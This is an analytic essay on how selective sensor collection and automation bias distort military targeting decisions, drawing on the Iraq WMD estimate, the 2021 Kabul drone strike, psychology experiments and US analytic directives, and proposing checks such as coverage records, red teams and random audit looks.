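The best-documented case of analysts misreading a change in collection comes from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. They put the stockpile at between 100 and 500 tonnes, much of it added in the previous year. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and post-war investigators found no credible sign that it had resumed production. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry's report, traces the mistake mainly to satellite pictures of trucks.

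From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots, with suspicious signs at about 11 sites. The most important sign was a tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, which had accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts took the tankers as evidence of chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of shipments that army units already had the weapons, and concluded from this that Iraq had produced more within the past year. Even if each of these three inferences had an 80% chance of being right, provided the one before it was right, the final conclusion would have had only a 51% chance. The commission criticised the analysts for not carrying the uncertainty forward from one inference to the next.

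After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, inspected in depth the two sites with the strongest signs of chemical munitions and found none. One was at Al Musayyib, which Secretary of State Colin Powell had cited to the UN Security Council. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, re-examined its pictures of the barracks there and concluded they showed conventional maintenance and logistics.

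The satellites' schedule had changed in the meantime. Until 2000, the United States had photographed Iraq mainly to support its patrols of the no-fly zones. Imaging of suspected weapons programmes more than doubled in 2001 and 2002. It expanded over Baghdad and suspect sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more trucks.

Some invented figures show how this could mislead them. Suppose tankers visit a depot on one day in five. A satellite that photographs the depot on five days a month will record one visit on average. If it photographs the depot on 20 days a month instead, it will record four. Sightings have quadrupled, but the share of pictures with a tanker is still 20%. An analyst who counts the pictures as well as the tankers will see that the visits have not become more frequent.

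This comparison needs older pictures, and there were few of Al Musayyib. The NGA had not photographed the barracks regularly before March 2002 because nobody had linked them to chemical or biological weapons. A rise in sightings could reflect Iraqi behaviour at a site under regular observation, but analysts had no baseline for Al Musayyib. They still reported confidently that activity there had expanded.

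According to the commission, not all analysts were fully aware of the change in imaging, and the collectors had not explained it adequately. The commission could not rule out that extra photography had contributed to the apparent increase, but it did not claim to know by how much. CIA analysts replied in March 2005 that they had seen activity fall in late 2002 despite the higher volume of imagery, so the spring increase was not "solely a function of collection frequency".

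Their reply is partly persuasive, because fewer sightings in more pictures do suggest a real change on the ground. But that change could have been an army moving ordinary ammunition before an expected invasion, which is how a US intelligence paper of May 2002 had described Iraq's unusual logistics. The commission considered over-reliance on the tankers, a fault of judgement, the main error. The missing count of pictures was a separate fault that hid a collection bias from people who could have allowed for it.

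Other sources appeared to support the satellite pictures. Agencies rated only six of the human reports that Iraq had resumed production as moderately reliable, and none as highly reliable. A former CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on confidence about biological weapons. Virtually all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. In the President's Daily Brief, a run of short items on one topic could also look like confirmation, even when they all came from the same source.

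### What US analytic standards require

According to the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring reviews of how well intelligence products explain uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned this into rules for analysts in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, replaced it with a new version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has since been amended.

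Under Directive 203, analysts should identify critical information gaps and work with collectors to fill them. They should explain how gaps affect a judgement, state any assumptions they use to bridge them, acknowledge significant contrary information and assess plausible alternatives. When describing a source, they can mention factors such as its completeness, its age and "technical elements of collection". An analyst who followed this guidance when assessing the compound would probably have written that the drone flew only at night and that the shed might be a packing house. But the directive does not call for a list of looks or refused requests, or for a note when looks become more frequent.

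The directive also defines terms for ranges of probability. A chance of 80% to 95% is "very likely" and one of 20% to 45% is "unlikely", so double counting in the three-report example would change the assessment of a rocket store from "unlikely" to "very likely".

Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to provide a numbered note for each source on which a specific part of the analysis depends. It strongly encourages a summary of the sources' strengths and weaknesses, including which of them are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". That summary would be the natural place to disclose that a telephone call had prompted the video. But the directive also discourages exhaustive lists, and forbids analysts from adding optional references solely to show how widely they searched. These limits keep reports readable, but they also discourage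 analysts from listing the sensor looks that found nothing.

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still includes Directives 203 and 206, neither of which mentions target packages. Directive 203 applies to analytic products from the intelligence community, which includes the Defense Intelligence Agency, so it should cover an assessment that the agency contributes to a package. Directive 206 covers only the types of product that agencies have put on a central list and send outside their own organisation. Its definition of a product includes databases, so a target database could qualify if an agency listed it.

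Neither directive clearly applies to the whole package that a military command's staff put together for a strike, though parts of it may come from covered products. A command could adopt the rules voluntarily, but Directive 203 lets analysts adapt its standards to a product's purpose and deadline. Directive 206 also lets them issue a product without full sourcing during time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. At the compound, the approver permitted the strike on the fourth day, so the full sourcing could have arrived after the decision.

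### What a package would have to contain

For collection bias to be visible, the package needs a summary of the coverage record, which is a log of all looks taken, refused or dropped, with their times, reasons and results. It also needs some information that only the analysts can supply. For the compound, it might look like this:

| Entry | At the compound |
|---|---|
| Time and result of every look, including those that failed or found nothing | Three nights of video, 10 p.m. to 2 a.m.; 12 of 72 hours, none in daylight |
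| What each look was for, and how well the sensor could see it | Trucks in the yard, clearly visible; fields behind the shed out of view |
| Reason for each look, and the report that prompted it | One telephone call at 11 p.m. |
| Requests that staff refused, cancelled or diverted | Any request for an afternoon flight, with the reason for refusing it |
| Images that software discarded | Number, times, and the filter's rule and version |
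| Reports that share an origin | The prior already includes the call; the second and third nights add little to the first |
| Changes in how often sensors looked | No video before the call, so no baseline for night traffic |
| Rival explanations, and the look most likely to separate them | Packing house; an afternoon flight to check for farmers |

Directive 203 already calls for alternative explanations, and a good source summary under Directive 206 would cover shared origins. The entries on refused requests, discarded images and changes in collection go beyond both directives. All eight entries would fit on a page, with the full log available for checking, though a hurried approver might still misread the page.

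The entry on discarded images is the hardest to supply afterwards, because the satellite has to record each discard as it happens. Geng and colleagues include this in their design, which keeps the time, place, model version and selection history of observations. At 200 bytes per entry, a log of 10,000 discarded images would take up 2 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. The log could not restore a lost picture of the farmers, but it could show that the satellite had photographed the compound at three in the afternoon and that its software had discarded the image.

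## Approving a strike on selected evidence

A summary of where and when sensors looked would fit on one page, but the target package may not contain it. An approver who reads the file on the compound without that page may never realise that no drone flew by day. Another might notice the missing hours but not know how much they matter, and a third might understand the gap but have only an hour to decide. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that in many situations the person making the final decision may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge an AI system's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

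Psychologists have studied all three problems to some extent, mostly with students and simple tasks.

### Gaps that nobody notices

Some of the early evidence comes from experiments in the 1970s with fault trees, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel and the ignition. When the researchers left branches out, people were quite insensitive to the omission. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged the problem it covered to be more important. A target file could have both effects. Three entries for three nights of trucks may seem like stronger evidence than a single entry, although the second and third nights add almost nothing, and few readers would notice that an entry headed "packing house" was missing.

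Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested something closer to selective collection. In his experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed, and showed numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants were told this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

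In one round, participants saw 150 first, then 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that both hidden numbers were 50, 70 or 90, which average 70, so the best estimate was:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The four visible numbers average 130. Among the 74 people who did this version, the median answer was 120, halfway between that average and the control group's median of 110. The 38 people in the control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, which gave them no extra information.

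Of 224 participants in three versions of the task, about a third reasoned more or less correctly, while 51 ignored the hidden numbers and averaged only those on the screen. Most of the others fell in between and were inconsistent from round to round. Many had apparently not thought about the hidden numbers. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since almost 80% could give the right average for numbers above or below 100 when Enke asked them directly.

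Enke scored this neglect from 0, for a correct estimate, to 1, for an average of the visible numbers only. A one-sentence hint to pay attention to the numbers that were not shown cut the median score from 0.50 to 0.10. The mean fell less, from 0.50 to 0.30, because some participants' estimates were still far from correct. Simpler visible numbers also helped, even though the hidden ones were no easier to infer. Giving participants the right answer after each round did not help. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could see two other people's estimates and revise their own, but most kept their first answer.

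These results suggest that a thick file could make a gap harder to notice, because reading the intercepts and checking the images takes up attention. They also suggest that a validation board member who has spotted the missing afternoon may not persuade the others by proposing a lower probability, and would probably do better to name the flight that nobody made. Enke's participants at least knew the rule that hid the numbers, whereas an approver usually won't know how a tasking agent chose its observations.

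*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) later found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game, where players could learn from other people's results but overlooked how those results had been selected. The error was worse when the other people were more sophisticated. A more capable tasking system might have a similar effect if it is better at finding what it was told to look for, though nobody has tested that.

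### Known gaps of unknown size

People who know their evidence is one-sided still make too little allowance for it. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students at San Jose State University summaries of six legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments, but most of the students read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments. With every case, the students were reminded that the jurors had seen more.

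Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who had read both. The arguments added no facts to the background summary, so the students could have worked out roughly what the missing side would say.

Hearing only one side also made the students slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who heard one side and 11.1 for those who heard both. Students who heard one side should have given wider ranges, because they had more to be unsure about. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those of the students who saw only the plaintiff's side were worse. Brenner and colleagues explain that people feel surer of a story when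 it is coherent, meaning that nothing in it conflicts. A file with a call from a known fighter and three nights of loading trucks is very coherent in this sense.

The researchers repeated the test with video, showing 203 students actors delivering closing arguments of nearly four minutes in two of the cases. Predictions averaged 12.6 votes after the plaintiff's lawyer and 7.7 after the defendant's, a gap of 4.9 votes compared with 2.8 in the written version. The arguments were longer and the cases fewer, so video itself may not have caused the increase, but it did not remove the bias.

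A simple question removed much of the effect of reading only one side. In the last experiment, 149 Stanford students read one side of each of two cases. Before predicting, half of them were asked whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. In this group, predictions from students who had read opposite sides differed by 2.7 votes, compared with 7.1 in the other group. The students who were asked rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker on average, which suggests that the others had failed to consider those arguments rather than considered them and judged them weak.

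A general warning may help less. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, asked people how common various causes of death were, and traced their mistakes partly to disproportionate exposure and to how memorable some deaths are. People could not correct for these influences even when told to avoid them. Enke's hint was also general but worked better, probably because his participants could easily calculate a likely value for a hidden number once they thought of it. A line saying "collection may be biased" would be of little use to an approver, because nothing in the file on the compound would let them calculate how often farmers visit.

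Analysts could tell the approver how likely an afternoon flight is to change the estimate, and by how much. By the estimates used earlier, such a flight would film farmers at about 30 of every 95 compounds with night loading, and 27 of those 30 would be civilian. A single flight would therefore have roughly a one in three chance of cutting the probability that the compound is not civilian from 53% to 10%, and a two in three chance of raising it to 72%. The estimate should stay at 53% until the flight takes place, because the lack of a flight is not evidence that the compound is civilian. But an approver with these figures could see that the estimate might change a great deal by the next evening.

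### Too little time

An approver who understands a gap in the evidence may still have to decide before anyone can fill it. That can be reasonable if, for example, a launcher is about to fire, because waiting for another look could lead to more deaths than a mistaken strike would. The experiments don't show when the risk is justified, but they give some idea of how time pressure affects judgement.

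Studying the same file for a few more minutes would probably not help much, and that time would be more useful for sending another drone. Enke's participants spent about 48 seconds on each task, and the slower ones made slightly smaller errors. If the extra time caused the smaller errors, someone who completely ignored the hidden numbers would have needed about four more minutes per task to get the answer right.

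In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested people under much tighter limits. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, each with some features partly or wholly hidden. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

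Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. They did so about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a worse view, so the result doesn't separate the effect of hurry from that of a poor picture. The experiment also differs greatly from the situation of a commander who has an hour and knows that the file lacks daylight video. Evidence on that situation comes mostly from real strikes. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings that their intelligence was out of date, so even when an approver knows about a gap, there is no guarantee that anyone will close it.

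### Automation bias and military training

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, as when an approver accepts a false label on a photograph. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an approver never asks about an afternoon because the tasking agent did not flag it.

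Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers 25% of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, but the pattern fits their theory that people with slight experience of AI become overconfident in it and those with more learn its limits. People also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

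Military training may help people judge AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets also changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when they believed it was still in training (4.6%). This belief made almost no difference to the civilians.

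The cadets started out better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference in automation bias after accounting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not establish that training caused it. Both groups failed to follow correct recommendations in about 45% of trials, either because they distrusted the algorithm or were confident in their own answers.

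This is encouraging for errors that an approver can see. A cadet could reject bad advice by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. Collection bias removes the evidence needed for such a check, because the video of trucks at the compound fits the assessment that it is a rocket store. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could not measure errors of omission, which are the more likely kind when a tasking agent leaves something out.

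None of these experiments varied automated sensor tasking. In Enke's experiment, a computer chose which numbers to show, but it followed a fixed rule that everybody knew. A 2023 study by Mary Frame and colleagues, which Kahn and colleagues cite, is closer, but it concerns decision aids for planning intelligence-gathering routes, not for approving strikes. It is still unknown whether trained approvers would notice the difference between a file from a system that looked around the clock and one from a system that looked only when it predicted it would find something. A direct test would give officers both kinds of file on the same set of sites and count how many asked for another look.

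Officers may do better than students because they have legal advisers, colleagues whose job includes raising objections, and usually more than a minute to think. They also know that sensors have limits. But a commander whose port is under rocket fire badly wants to find the rockets, whereas Brenner's students had no stake in either side of a dispute. The officers' material is also more complicated, and complexity made neglect worse in Enke's experiment.

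Experience with automated weapons gives little reason to assume that training solves the problem. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice had been to default to the automated settings. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita studied Army and Navy air defence incidents alongside accidents involving cars and airliners, and concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors.

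### The white car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, US forces killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family in a drone strike, mistakenly believing that his car carried a bomb. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, published the names of the dead. Seven were children, the youngest two years old. The strike shows how trained staff interpreted hours of live video that resulted from an earlier choice of where to look. It is not evidence about tasking software, because people directed the drones.

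General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described the day of the strike at a press briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). He said a bombing at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. In the 36 hours before the strike, staff received more than 60 reports of further threats, some of which conflicted. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. The strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to be using, and as many as six Reaper drones began watching it on the morning of the strike.

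A white Corolla arrived at 8:52. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The drones followed the car as it picked up another man with a bag and drove to a second compound, which US officials later learned contained an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation. The men unloaded bags and jugs there at 11:19. At about the same time, the staff received sensitive intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. The car went to an office building, returned to the aid organisation's compound at 2:00, and left at 3:47 after several men had loaded the boot with what analysts took to be explosives. After dropping off his passengers one by one, Ahmadi backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport at 4:51, and the missile hit two minutes later.

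The drones had followed the car for eight hours. For four hours and 50 minutes of that, the car was at the aid organisation's compound or the office building, where an overhead camera could not show what people were doing indoors. The rest of the day looks much like a shared commute. Each stop was consistent with both a bomb plot and ordinary work.

Such a day might add little evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the car had a 10% chance of carrying a bomb after the visit to the first compound, and that every attacker's car would spend the day collecting passengers, stopping at offices and loading containers, as would half of ordinary work cars. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so eight hours of video raise the probability only to 18%. To estimate that ratio, the staff would have needed to know how other cars in Kabul spent the day.

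McKenzie said his forces tracked many other people, but none as closely as the Corolla, "because of the limitations on our resources", so they had much less video of the others. He also said that rockets were fired at the airport from the first compound less than 24 hours after the strike. So the compound was probably a sound lead, and the mistake was to follow this car from it. It is unclear from McKenzie's account whether any drone stayed over the compound after the Corolla left.

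The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that he interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, over 45 days. He found that the strike cell, the team in Qatar that ran the operation, had made a series of assumptions over the eight hours. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias means interpreting new evidence to fit an existing belief. Once staff had connected the car with the compound, they saw jugs as explosives and a man who approached the car as a co-conspirator.

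Said's findings mainly concern how people interpreted the evidence. In Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, Said describes the "interpretation" of the intelligence as flawed. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that his team examined the strike cell's communications and the same data the cell had. This is a good way to find errors of judgement but is less suited to finding collection bias, because reviewers who watch the same recordings also see one car in detail and very little of the others.

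The strike cell missed one vital piece of evidence in the video. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review found the footage showed signs of children at the site two minutes before the missile launch. McKenzie said staff who went back over the footage found a few partly hidden figures moving briefly in the courtyard. Nearly all of the day's surveillance was of the car, and the crew had only a couple of minutes to study the place where they would hit it.

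The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the other intelligence was. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence used in such strikes "razor thin" and noted that Said's public summary was one page long. Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said recommended better information sharing during an operation and procedures to reduce confirmation bias.

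McKenzie gave two descriptions of the time available that are hard to reconcile. He said that this "was not a rushed strike", because the team had followed the car for eight hours and checked what it saw against other intelligence. He also said that the team "did not have the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life. He may have been sincere in both. The staff did not have enough time to learn how the driver normally spent his days. They probably knew this, but did not realise how little they could learn from one day of surveillance without that knowledge.

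Live video gave the strike cell an almost continuous record of one car, without the missing hours that spoiled the file on the invented compound, but it could not correct the choice of car. McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to be safer because there would be more time to watch a target with several aircraft and learn its pattern of life. Several days of video might well have revealed an aid worker's routine. More aircraft over the same car on the same day would have added much less, and one of the six Reapers might have been more useful following a different white Corolla.

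## Finding and correcting gaps before approval

An approver in Kabul could have asked how other white Corollas spent that day, and the lack of an answer would have shown how little the eight hours of video could establish. Approvers can ask similar questions about any target package, then approve, refuse or order another look. Commands can also build checks into the process so that finding a gap does not depend on one busy person thinking to look for it. Armed forces already partly use some of these checks, while others are only proposals.

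### Questions to ask about a package

The approver should start by asking who or what chose where and when the sensors looked, and why. At the compound, the reason was a single late-night phone call, so the approver should ask about the daylight hours. The answer matters most when the same people or program proposed the target and planned the sensor coverage, because nobody else had a reason to look elsewhere. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. Both may be right, but an approver would also have needed to know who decided that the site needed no new image.

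The next question is how many looks found nothing. In the earlier example of software that searches images for rocket crates, if the looks are independent, the probability is 75% when two of four looks produce images of crates, but 6% when two of ten do. If the staff cannot say how many looks there were, the package should wait until somebody finds out.

The approver also needs to know the age of the newest image, as well as the date of the latest review, because reviewing old images can't show what has changed since they were taken. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab site repeatedly without correcting its entry, a failure that 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) raised in a July letter. At the 2% yearly turnover assumed earlier, a file that started at 99% falls to about 86% when its last image is seven years old. An approver who requires 90% should ask for a new image.

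The approver should then ask what anyone looked for that would count against the target. At the compound, nobody looked for such evidence. A line in the file such as "no sign of civilians" would therefore not show that civilians were absent, because no sensor covered the hours when farmers or children would have been there. The approver also needs evidence about the particular building. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper described the school as being on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (the IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guard). Even if the base was active, the building could still have been a school behind its own wall, and only evidence about the building itself could settle what it was.

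Finally, the approver should ask which reports share a cue, and count those as little more than one report until an analyst can justify more. In the earlier example of three reports, this made the difference between 31% and 88%. A single report can also seem confirmed because it has circulated widely. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and the military began planning a response. An officer who heard it from three commands would still have had only one source. Asking to see the original image or intercept is a quick way to check whether reports share a source.

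### Sending a package back

A dissatisfied approver can withhold permission, but refusal alone does not help the staff find the missing evidence. A useful order specifies what to observe, when, and with which sensor, and states in advance what each result would change.

The approver could order an afternoon flight over the compound to look for farmers, and tell staff to drop the target if any farmers appear. If none appear, the probability rises only to 72%, still too low for an approver who requires 90%. The order could also include a search for a launch rail, which is very rare at civilian compounds. Finding one would raise the probability from 72% to 99%, while finding none would lower it to about 61%, and the approver would have to hold the package until there was better evidence.

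This takes at least a day, during which the group might fire the rockets or move them. It also fails easily, because staff who receive a vague request for "more collection" may come back with a fourth night of truck sightings, since that flight is the easiest to arrange. The commander's priorities matter as well. An officer in a headquarters that counts approved targets each day has little reason to return one. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

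Analysts need a similar power, since they are more likely than the approver to notice that a building has changed. In his July letter, Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows. A sound procedure would suspend a target when an analyst objects, until a named person has answered the objection. It would need some protection against overuse, because a single mistaken objection could delay a strike on a genuine rocket store for days.

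### Coverage records

The approver can get all the answers in minutes if somebody has already collected them. Otherwise the staff may have to search schedules, chat logs and several databases while the approver waits. Storing a coverage record is cheap, and the main cost is connecting systems that different services and companies built separately.

Parts of such a record are already in use. British doctrine requires staff to record changes they make during a flight, and Lattice stores the origin of each task. But neither supplies a target package with a log of every look taken, refused or dropped.

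Search-and-rescue coordinators come closer. After a crew searches a stretch of sea for a missing boat, the coordinator logs the area and estimates the chance that the crew would have seen the boat if it had been there. Suppose the boat had a 40% probability of being in that area and the crew had a 75% chance of spotting it. If they find nothing, the probability falls to 14%:

(0.40 × 0.25) / (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60) = 14%

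The coordinator can then send the next crew somewhere more promising. Targeting staff could treat an empty gate or yard the same way.

Secrecy makes this harder for a military. An enemy who obtained the full log would learn when there are usually no sensors overhead, so a command has good reason to restrict it and give the approver a summary. But that may keep the log from the analyst most likely to notice a gap. The log may also omit looks that the software considered and rejected, or sit in a tool that nobody on the targeting staff opens, as the 2019 note about Minab did.

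### Red teams and automated critics

A red team is a group outside the planning staff that argues for other explanations. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published in 2022 after several mistaken strikes, including the one in Kabul, included red teaming as a way to avoid misidentifying targets. Under the plan, red teams would work independently and continuously, and their review would sometimes be a deliberate step in the targeting cycle.

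The military put some of this into practice. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Army reopened its red team school with a six-week course in August 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command, which oversees the most secretive US special operations units, developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. But Army officials later said they had stopped funding the school's instructors and a shared data platform on civilian harm. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives.

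The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings. Its vice director replied that it already supplied procedures for strike cells and training in cognitive bias, but the inspector general said the vice director had offered no further evidence. The plan's official status is unclear. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. But the inspector general found that Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, although commands had already lost or reassigned many of the staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General's February 2026 advisory on best practices in targeting is classified, so outsiders cannot judge which other checks commands have adopted.

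Red teams require a lot of staff. If two people spent three hours on each of 50 packages a day, a command would need about 38 people working eight-hour shifts. Red teams can also become a formality, especially if planners learn which objections they can safely ignore. A red team might well have suggested that the compound was a packing house, but it would have been arguing from the same three nights of video. To test its explanation, a red team needs the authority to order its own surveillance. Even two hours of drone time a day would have been enough to observe the yard one afternoon.

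A second tasking agent could present the opposing case for far more packages, though approvers might come to rely on it instead of raising objections themselves. Its value depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first agent. Suppose each agent misses the correct civilian explanation at 20% of sites. Both would miss it at 4% of sites if their failures were independent, but the figure could stay close to 20% if the second agent were a copy of the same model with the same town data. A command could reduce the overlap by using a different model, withholding the first agent's conclusion, and asking the second agent for signs that would indicate that the site is a packing house.

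Since Minab, US Central Command has adopted a limited form of automated criticism. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. It also searches for "factors that would disqualify a target", according to a description quoted in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The command has also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

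These changes address the fault at Minab fairly directly, because evidence of the school already existed in satellite archives and on the internet. They would help less at the compound, where no sensor had recorded the farmers and a small packing house might have no website. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst who accepts one of its warnings still has to get the database entry changed, or the same wrong label could appear in the next package.

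### Rules that would block approval

A stricter remedy is to require staff to look for contrary signs before a package can go forward. They would have to name a sign that is common at civilian sites and rare at military ones, then send a sensor at an hour when that sign should be visible. Allam reports that the 2022 plan called for a related measure, real-time mapping of where civilians are, which would give staff some of this evidence before they propose a target. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites research suggesting that AI could help by giving planners more information about civilian patterns of life. Requiring staff to look for contrary signs at every target would go further, and it remains a proposal.

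Extra video collection would take a lot of sensor time in a large war. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran after a month. Collecting one more hour of video on each would have required 18 drones flying around the clock for that month. A command could exempt targets whose function is obvious, such as a warship at sea, and use existing images where they are recent enough.

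Staff in a hurry could also satisfy the rule with a search that is very unlikely to change the assessment. Suppose they look for an ambulance, which a drone would see at 1% of civilian compounds and 0.1% of military ones. Seeing one would be strong evidence that the compound is civilian, but this will hardly ever happen, and not seeing one multiplies the odds that the compound is military by only 1.01. Not seeing farmers, who are a far more common sight than ambulances at civilian compounds, multiplies those odds by 2.35. The rule should therefore require a minimum frequency for the sign at civilian sites, perhaps 50%, as well as a much lower frequency at military ones.

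Expiry dates that block approval would be much easier to manage if staff spread the checks over peacetime. A list of 5,000 buildings with a limit of four and a half years would produce about three expired files a day. At 20 minutes each, one analyst could check a day's files in an hour. If staff leave the checks until the week before a war, they will take about 1,667 hours, and some files will probably expire just when the commander wants to use them.

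The software for this would not be complicated. The Reader Supported News account of Minab says planners can already adjust Maven's target lists to favour measures such as distance or the probability of destroying the target. They could also filter the lists by the age of the newest image. It would be harder to stop people from working around the limit. If the limit ran from the last review, an analyst could renew a file by looking at the same old image, so it should run from the date of the image. Commanders will also want an emergency override. Requiring a name and a reason for each override would discourage casual use, though it would not stop a determined commander.

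### Audit looks

All of these checks depend on somebody suspecting the right thing. An audit look points a sensor at a randomly chosen place and time, so it can measure what the tasking system misses without anyone first suspecting a gap. There appears to be no public account of a military using audit looks for strike decisions, though the statistics behind them are old and simple.

Suppose a system makes 1,200 looks a day at sites on a target list. Staff reserve 5% of them, or 60, for sites and hours drawn at random from all those the system chose not to observe. Analysts then check each of these 60 looks for contrary evidence, such as farmers at a suspected rocket store. The miss rate is the share of all the unchosen hours in which a look would have found such evidence.

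If the miss rate were 5%, the chance that 60 random looks would all come back without contrary evidence would be:

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

So if all 60 do come back that way, the staff can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of looks:

| Random looks with no missed contrary evidence | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence | Days needed at 60 a day |
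|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | half a day |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The system may still miss contrary evidence even if the check result is clean. If the true miss rate were 1%, 60 looks would still find no contrary evidence 55% of the time. If one of the 60 looks finds contrary evidence, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to nearly 8%, and staff should immediately suspend that target as well as counting the miss.

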